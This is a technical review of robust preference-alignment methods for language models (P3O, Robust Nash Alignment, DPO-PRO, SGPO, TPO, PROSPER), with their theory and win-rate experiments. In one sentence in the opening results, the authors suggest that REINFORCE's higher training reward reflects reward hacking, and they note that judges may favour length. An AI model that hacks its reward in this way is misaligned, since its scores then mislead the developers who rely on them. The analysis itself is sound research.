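The experiments trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter model to act as a helpful assistant. The baselines were DPO; REINFORCE, a standard reward-based algorithm; and Nash-EMA, a method from Munos and colleagues that also trains against an average of past policies but without pessimism. PRPO is a version of P3O that uses a reward model. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The table gives P3O's win rates in percent, using the best saved version of each model.

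| P3O against | Summaries | Assistant, judged on helpfulness | Assistant, judged on helpfulness and brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65 | 69 | 60 |
| REINFORCE | 63 | 54 | 60 |
| Nash-EMA | 66 | 33 | 59 |
| PRPO | 53 | 59 | 51 |

On summaries, P3O beat every other method, and its lead grew with longer training. In comparisons of each method's final version rather than its best one, P3O won 72% of the time against DPO and 70% against Nash-EMA. REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods on the training reward, as one would expect if it were hacking that reward.

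However, the judge of the summaries was instructed to prefer "very short and high quality summaries". P3O's summaries were about as long as the ones people preferred in the training data, while DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced longer ones. Some of P3O's lead may therefore come from the instruction to prefer short summaries.

In the assistant experiments, whether Nash-EMA beat P3O depended on the judge's instructions. REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers about 40% to 50% longer than P3O's, and REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its answers as lists. Nash-EMA won 67% of its comparisons with P3O when the instructions mentioned only helpfulness, but 41% when they also included avoiding overly verbose answers.

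Treating the two sets of instructions as two possible preference functions gives a small version of the joint worst case. Over the five assistants and both sets of instructions, P3O's lowest win rate is 33% and Nash-EMA's is 41%, so Nash-EMA, which doesn't use pessimism, is the safer choice by that measure. A developer who already knows that users dislike long answers should just use the second set of instructions.

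### Robust Nash Alignment

P3O is most cautious about responses missing from the data. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which the developer has an estimate for every pair of responses, but any estimate could be somewhat wrong. The errors might come from noisy labels or changes in who uses the model.

For m responses, a preference function consists of m(m − 1)/2 probabilities, one for each pair. Each has an estimate p̂, and the distance from it to another value p is

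p log(p/p̂) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂)).

The ambiguity set contains every preference function for which these distances add up to at most ρ. Because ρ limits their sum, an adversary may use all of it on a single pair or spread it over several.

Narrow majorities are the easiest to change. In the running example, reducing B's win over C (0.6) to a tie requires a budget of 0.020, compared with 0.087 for C's win over A (0.7) and 0.511 for A's win over B (0.9). With a budget of 0.02 and no KL penalties, the minimax winner's worst-case win rate falls from 0.5 to 0.444.

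The set doesn't account for how many comparisons support each estimate. Changing a probability based on ten labels counts as much as changing the same probability based on ten thousand. The set that Gupta and colleagues use does account for this, because a function that contradicts many labels fits the data worse than one that contradicts a few.

### Why the worst case is hard to compute

The full objective is that of the regularized game of Munos and colleagues, with the same KL penalties of weight τ, except that the adversary picks the preference function as well as the opponent. For a fixed policy, the developer has to find the combination of opponent and preference function that gives the lowest value of this objective.

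The opponent's penalty makes this hard. Without it, some single response would always be the hardest opponent, so the developer could solve a routine convex problem for each response to find its worst preference function, then keep the lowest result. With the penalty, the opponent usually mixes responses, and the best mixture depends on the preference function, which in turn depends on the mixture. Replacing the opponent with the soft minimum leaves a concave function to minimize over a convex set. Such a function can have many local minima, and Ahmed and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method for all cases is known.

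The method therefore solves an easier game with four players. The policy and a multiplier λ are updated to raise the score, while the opponent and the preference function are updated to lower it. A penalty replaces the fixed limit on the preference function's distance. It adds λ to the score for each unit of distance above ρ and subtracts λ for each unit below. All four players update at once, using gradients adjusted to reduce cycling.

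The substitute has to set the price before seeing the opponent, which can only lower the value. Its value is therefore a safe underestimate of the true worst case, apart from a small correction δ for keeping all the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Ahmed and colleagues prove that it is too low by at most

ρ · λ_min,

where λ_min is the lowest price allowed. The proof requires λ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), since a high enough price makes the adversary's joint choice of opponent and preference function a convex problem. Under a further condition, the gap disappears.

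Without that further condition, the bound is useful only if ρ is small compared with τ. With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, as in one of the experiments below, λ_min is at least 5 and the bound on the gap is 1, which guarantees nothing about a win rate. Reducing the bound to 0.05 at the same τ requires ρ to be 0.01 or less.

The guarantee can also require many rounds. Apart from the gap, the average policy approaches the best worst case at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds, but the constant in this bound includes a worst-case factor that grows like e^(1/τ). For τ = 0.05 and three equally likely responses, that factor is about 70 million.

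### Small games and movie reviews

Ahmed and colleagues began with 60 small games of three responses each. In each game, preferences formed a cycle with one narrow majority (51.5% to 54%) and two large ones (75% to 90%). The baseline was NashMD, which solves the regularized game as if the estimated preferences were exact. For the robust policy, they solved the adversary's problem exactly instead of using the four-player substitute.

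At training radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the robust policy's worst-case value, including the KL penalties, was higher than the baseline's by 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049. It was higher in all 60 games and closed at least 91% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible value. But training with too large a radius did harm. The policy trained at a radius of 0.4 beat the baseline in only 25% of the games when the true uncertainty was 0.1, and in none of them when it was 0.05.

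The games were meant to show how easily an adversary can reverse a narrow majority, but the larger budgets also let the adversary remove some strong preferences. Under the paper's distance formula, reducing a 75% majority to a tie requires a distance of only 0.144, although the paper describes large majorities as beyond the adversary's reach. The improvements therefore don't come only from fragile majorities.

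Reversing a narrow majority can change the minimax winner a lot while only slightly lowering the old policy's worst-case win rate. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which A beats B with a 52.75% majority, and B beats C and C beats A with 82.5% majorities. The minimax winner splits about 96% of its probability equally between A and B. If the narrow majority flips, B beats both other responses, and the new minimax winner always plays B. Under the new preferences, the old policy still has a worst-case win rate of 47.4%, compared with 50% for the new one.

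The next test used 8,000 movie reviews from the IMDb dataset, with eight possible continuations for each. The simulated annotators were split into three groups, one preferring detailed writing, one concise and one balanced. The estimated preferences weighted the groups equally. Ahmed and colleagues then drew 600 other sets of weights within a given distance of equal weights and counted how often the robust policy won at least half of its comparisons with the baseline.

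It did so for at least 76.6% of the weights at every combination of training and test radius. With the smallest training radius, the share fell from 98.6% to 84.4% as the weights moved further from equal. Larger training radii gave lower shares, so training more cautiously didn't help here.

The 98.6% figure is surprisingly high for weights so close to equal. If the baseline had found a minimax winner for the average preferences, no policy could beat it under those preferences, and small changes in the weights should favor each policy about equally often. The KL penalty or incomplete training may have kept the baseline from finding that winner. Exact ties may also explain the result, because the measure counts them in the robust policy's favor. In either case, much of this advantage may have little to do with uncertain preferences. The measure also ignores the size of each win, and random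 weights are a weaker test than the worst ones.

### Summaries with outside judges

For open-ended text, Ahmed and colleagues used a version of the method that works from sampled responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts and used the preference model PairRM to estimate preferences. PairRM scores each response in light of the one it is compared with, so its preferences don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. About 1.4% of the triples of responses they examined formed cycles.

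Three other language models then compared the robust policy's summaries with NashMD's on 1,000 posts. The training did not use these models, so they stand in for users whose preferences differ from the estimates.

| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust policy won in five of the six cases and roughly tied in the other. Moving from the smaller to the larger radius raised the win rate by 24 percentage points with Nemotron-3 as the judge but lowered it by 8 with DeepSeek-R1, so a developer would have trouble choosing a radius without knowing who the eventual users will be.

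The experiment also changed two things at once, and either could explain the better results. NashMD trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, while the robust method trains a separate opponent and a pessimistic preference model. Testing the separate opponent with fixed preferences would help to distinguish the two effects. Ahmed and colleagues write that their experiments "illustrate the method and verify no guarantee".

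## Do other robust preference methods also protect against new opponents?

Most of them don't. Many methods train a policy for the worst case over prompts, preference labels or groups of annotators, but few let the opponent change as well. Most are versions of DPO, which learns from a fixed dataset. Each entry has a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and DPO computes a margin for the pair:

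m = β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))].

The margin m is positive if training has shifted the odds toward the preferred response, relative to the reference policy. DPO minimizes the average of the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) over the dataset. This formula doesn't include an opponent. The rejected response is text recorded before training, and the loss doesn't measure how the policy's new responses would do against a rival's.

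### What each method lets an adversary change

A robust version of DPO minimizes the highest average loss over an ambiguity set around the data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the set itself, not only its radius, determines which shifts the method covers.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO-PRO, which lets the adversary change only preference labels. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets it change the margins. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines shifts in annotator groups, prompts and labels, and also classifies several earlier methods. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) lets the adversary lower each response's estimated reward, by more when the data provide less information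 about that response. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the worst case over both judging criteria and opponents.

| The adversary can change | Methods | Covers a new opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| preference labels | rDPO, DPO-PRO | no |
| estimated rewards | Robust DPO | no |
| margins | Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization | no |
| shares of annotator groups | GRPO (a group-robust DPO) | no |
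| groups, prompts and labels | TPO | no |
| the whole distribution of labeled pairs | KLDPO, WDPO | partly |
| criteria and opponents | Blackwell winner, PROSPER | yes |

KLDPO and WDPO limit how far the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels can move from the training data, as measured by KL divergence and Wasserstein distance respectively. Within that limit, the adversary can give more weight to pairs that contain a particular rival's responses. But under a KL limit it can't add responses that the data lack, and neither method compares the rival's responses with the policy's current ones. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the shifts that Wasserstein methods are meant to handle: differences between annotators, selection bias and changes in preferences over time.

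With Ahmed, Wang and Wang's penalty, the robust policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(−κ/β), where κ is how far off the response's estimated reward could be, and then rescales the probabilities. In their language-model test, a related reweighting gave a preference accuracy of 0.58, the same as plain DPO.

### DPO-PRO changes the preference probability of each pair

DPO-PRO starts from an estimate q of the probability that y₁ beats y₂. The adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies

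(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ,

which is a chi-squared limit on a single coin toss. The loss is linear in p, so the worst p is always at the edge of the allowed range. If the policy has shifted the odds toward y₁, the adversary lowers the probability to

p̂ = max{0, q − √(ρ q(1 − q))}.

If the policy has shifted them toward y₂, the adversary instead raises the probability to min{1, q + √(ρ q(1 − q))}. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.25, the square root is √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.2, so an adversary lowering the probability can bring it down to 0.6.

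This makes the policy much less confident. For a single pair with q = 0.8, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the robust loss is lowest at log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of y₁ over y₂ by about a million, and DPO-PRO multiplies them by 58. At ρ = 0.25, any majority below about 72% could become a tie or a minority, so the policy keeps the reference odds for such a pair.

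Kim, Verma and colleagues don't let the adversary change the response pairs, for two reasons. Developers control how they collect prompts and generate responses, so more data reduces the uncertainty about both, but it doesn't remove disagreement, inconsistency or changes of mind among annotators. They also argue that an adversary that controls the whole distribution can put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses, which makes training too cautious. These are good reasons for a method that deals with noisy labels, but they concern the training data, and collecting more responses from the reference policy doesn't show what a future competitor will write.

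DPO-PRO needs graded estimates of q, such as the average of several votes. If each pair has a single label, q is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO unless the developer first softens the labels.

The main experiment trained the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. A reward model supplied the "true" probabilities, and the experimenters mixed in reversed preferences during training. At a noise level of 20%, for example, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74. The experimenters report that DPO-PRO was more robust to this noise than plain DPO and earlier distributionally robust versions. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports the same for a simulated maternal health program, in which a language model writes the reward functions that decide who gets a phone call. Both experiments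 tested noisy labels, so neither result is evidence about new opponents.

### Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits first and the other (the follower) replies. In Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), the policy is the leader, and the follower picks the worst distribution of margins within Wasserstein distance ε of the current one. This distance is the average amount the margins have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

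The follower never writes a response, so it isn't an opponent, despite the name. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a different game with a similar name, which does cover changes of opponent. In that game, the follower reads the leader's response and then chooses a competing one, subject to a KL penalty.

Chu and colleagues claim that SGPO's regret is at most 2ε anywhere in the Wasserstein ball, while DPO's regret grows in proportion to the size of the shift. Regret here is a loss of log-likelihood, not of win rate. Their own formula for the follower's best reply undermines the comparison. If margins can take any value, the worst-case loss is exactly

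(average DPO loss) + ε.

The DPO loss never rises by more than 1 when a margin falls by 1, and it rises by almost 1 when the margin is already very negative. The follower therefore raises the loss most by lowering a tiny share of the margins by a large amount. With ε = 0.05, it could lower 0.1% of them by 50 each, which raises the average loss by almost 0.05. The worst case adds the same ε to every policy's loss, so the same policies minimize the robust loss and the DPO loss, and SGPO's exact solution can't have lower regret than DPO's. The definition of regret is also flawed, because it scores a policy on a fixed distribution of margins. That score depends only on the distribution, so every policy has a regret of zero.

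The training algorithm differs from the exact objective. It approximates the loss with straight line segments, restricts the margins to a window, and solves the follower's problem in small groups, so its updates may not match DPO's. The model also generates and ranks new responses during training, which starts from only 2,000 human-labeled pairs.

Against the fixed opponent in AlpacaEval 2.0, a Mistral 7B model trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 24.4%. DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone scored 9.0%, and SPA, another method in which the model labels its own data, scored 15.4%. For Llama 3 8B, the three scores were 33.3%, 20.6% and 21.9%. With ε set to zero, the Mistral model still scored 19.8%, so most of its lead over DPO came from the additional self-labeled data. Three different choices of starting pairs gave raw win rates of 24.5%, 29.1% and 32.9%, which rose with the average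 length of the answers.

### Annotator groups and TPO

Group-robust methods divide the data by who provided it and minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer B to A with probability 0.9. Across all annotators, A wins 74% of the time, and the best DPO margin for A over B is 1.05. Minimizing the higher of the two groups' losses instead gives a margin of 0, however small the second group is. This protects a minority of annotators, but the two responses being compared stay the same.

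TPO takes a milder approach and limits how far the group shares can move. If the second group's share can rise by at most 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%, the best margin falls to 0.66. TPO adds two further shifts within each group:

- The adversary can slightly alter a prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
- It can flip a fraction ρ of the labels, which adds ρ · max(m, 0) to the loss. For a positive margin, this is the same as telling DPO that each label is correct with probability 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the best margin for a pair is log 19 = 2.94, whereas plain DPO would raise it without limit.

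TPO puts an infinite penalty on changing the response pair, so the adversary never does it. Jian and Yang explain that the pairs are fixed in an offline dataset, which is true during training but not once the model is compared with new opponents.

In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on data built from a collection of emotional texts. They changed the shares of six groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and changed the reward function that produced the labels. The table gives preference accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. Dr.DPO is an earlier method for noisy pairs.

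| Method | Group shift, average | Group shift, worst group | All shifts, average | All shifts, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.80 | 76.15 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| Dr.DPO | 81.65 | 77.06 | 81.27 | 75.22 |
| WDPO | 82.72 | 78.90 | 84.21 | 78.76 |
| TPO, groups only | 82.96 | 76.76 | 82.06 | 76.11 |
| TPO | 84.61 | 81.65 | 85.25 | 79.94 |

TPO did best in all four columns. The group component alone barely helped the worst group, even when only the group shares changed. A version with only the prompt component reached 80.43% in that case, so small changes to the prompts seem to account for most of the improvement.

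### Why a robust loss need not give a robust win rate

Two policies can have the same DPO loss and very different win rates. In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. If the data compare only A with B, a policy that plays A 99% of the time and B 1% has the same loss as one that plays C 99% of the time, A 0.99% and B 0.01%. Both make A 99 times as likely as B, so their margins and losses are equal however an adversary changes the labels or the group shares. But against an opponent that always plays B, the first policy wins 89.6% of the time and the second wins 40.5%.

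More complete data don't solve the problem. Suppose the data cover all three pairs equally often, with exact probabilities and β = 0.1. Plain DPO then plays A about 80% of the time and C most of the rest, and its worst-case win rate is 0.34. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.25 stays at the reference policy. The margins come from a single score for each response, so raising A above B also means raising C above B or lowering C below A. Either change goes against a majority, and the adversary makes that majority larger. DPO-PRO's worst-case win rate is therefore the same as the reference policy's, which is 0.433 if that policy plays the three responses equally often, but 0.2 if it plays B 80% of the time and the others 10% each.

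Replacing the DPO loss with the win rate doesn't help if the adversary can also change the verdicts. Against an opponent that plays A, B and C equally often, always playing A wins 0.567 of the time, or 0.507 if an adversary can change 10% of the opponent's responses. If the adversary can instead change 10% of the comparisons in any way, it turns wins into losses, which lowers the win rate to 0.467 without changing the opponent.

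This adversary lowers the win rate of every policy that wins at least 10% of the time by the same 0.1, so the policy with the best average also has the best worst case. That policy is still to always play A, which wins only 0.3 against C. KL and chi-squared limits on the opponent's responses and the verdicts together have the same effect. The adversary gives more weight to losses and less to wins, so the worst case depends only on the policy's average win rate. To protect against new opponents, a developer needs to limit changes of opponent separately from changes in preferences, as Robust Nash Alignment does.

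### Blackwell winners

A judge might compare responses on several criteria, such as accuracy and brevity, with a separate preference function for each. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) extends the minimax winner to this case using a 1956 idea of David Blackwell's. The developer chooses a target set of acceptable results, for example a win rate of at least 40% on every criterion. The Blackwell winner is the policy whose results stay as close as possible to that set against the hardest opponent. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, it is the ordinary minimax winner.

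With several criteria, there may be no policy that wins at least 50% of the time against every opponent on every criterion. Suppose A beats B on comfort with probability 0.8, and B beats A on speed with probability 0.8. A policy that plays A with probability p wins with probability 0.2 + 0.3p against A on comfort and 0.5 − 0.3p against B on speed. The lower of the two is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 0.35. No policy meets the 40% target, and the Blackwell winner misses it by 5 percentage points.

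The policy can no longer guarantee half the wins by copying the opponent, because it has to commit before the adversary picks the opponent and the criterion. If the opponent committed first, the policy could copy it and win half the time on both criteria. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary self-play can't be extended directly to this setting because it matters who moves first. For a short list of responses, a linear program still finds the best policy, with one constraint for each combination of response and criterion.

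A weaker guarantee is still possible. With k criteria, a policy can play each criterion's minimax winner 1/k of the time. Each minimax winner wins at least half of the comparisons on its own criterion, so the policy's win rate on every criterion is at least 1/(2k) against any opponent, or 0.25 for two criteria and 0.05 for ten. No policy can guarantee more in general. If each criterion has a different response that always beats everything else on that criterion, any policy must play at least one of these responses with probability at most 1/k. Against an opponent that always plays that response, the policy's win rate on the matching criterion is at most 1/(2k).

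Bhatia and colleagues also use several criteria to explain choices that a single win rate can't explain. In their illustration, 60% of people prefer a comfortable driving policy to a fast one, yet a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either policy alone. Their user study of simulated driving found a similar pattern, and the Blackwell winner did better on overall preference than the minimax winner. This can happen when people judge a policy's behavior as a whole. If a judge sees just one response from each model, a mixture's win rate is always the average of its parts' win rates.

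### The maximum-entropy version

For language models, Zhang and colleagues penalize the opponent for diverging from the reference policy, using a KL penalty with weight β. Their objective on each prompt is the lowest soft minimum, as described earlier, across the criteria. If this value is v, the policy's win rate against any opponent ν is at least v − β · KL(ν‖π_ref) on every criterion. In the driving example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that plays A and B equally often, the even mixture has v = 0.414. Against an opponent that always plays A, the bound is 0.345, just below the actual win rate of 0.35.

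The maximum-entropy Blackwell winner is the policy with the highest average value over prompts. The training method, PROSPER, finds the worst criterion for each prompt, gives more weight to the reference policy's strongest responses on that criterion, and trains the policy to produce responses that beat them. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one policy from the run comes close to the best possible value if there are enough rounds, the regression errors are small and the reference policy covers the solution well. The theorem doesn't establish how high that value is.

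The PROSPER paper trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a checklist of criteria written for each prompt and Qwen3-14B as the judge. The baseline, RLCF, combines the checklist scores into a single reward. The paper also tested two simplified versions of PROSPER, one that kept the reference policy as a fixed opponent and one that used a single overall verdict from the judge. GPT-5-mini scored the models on two benchmarks, in percent.

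| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.6 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Letting the opponent adapt added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and about 4 on AlpacaEval. Using separate criteria added 5 points on Arena-Hard and almost nothing on AlpacaEval. In direct comparisons on 500 new prompts, PROSPER won about three-quarters of the time against the starting model and about two-thirds against RLCF. It also beat both simplified versions.

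The adversary in these experiments was weak because each update estimated the hardest opponent from only two samples of the reference policy. The direct comparisons also averaged verdicts over all checklist items. A policy could score well on that average and still lose badly on one criterion, so the results don't show whether PROSPER raised the win rate on the worst criterion, which is what its objective targets.
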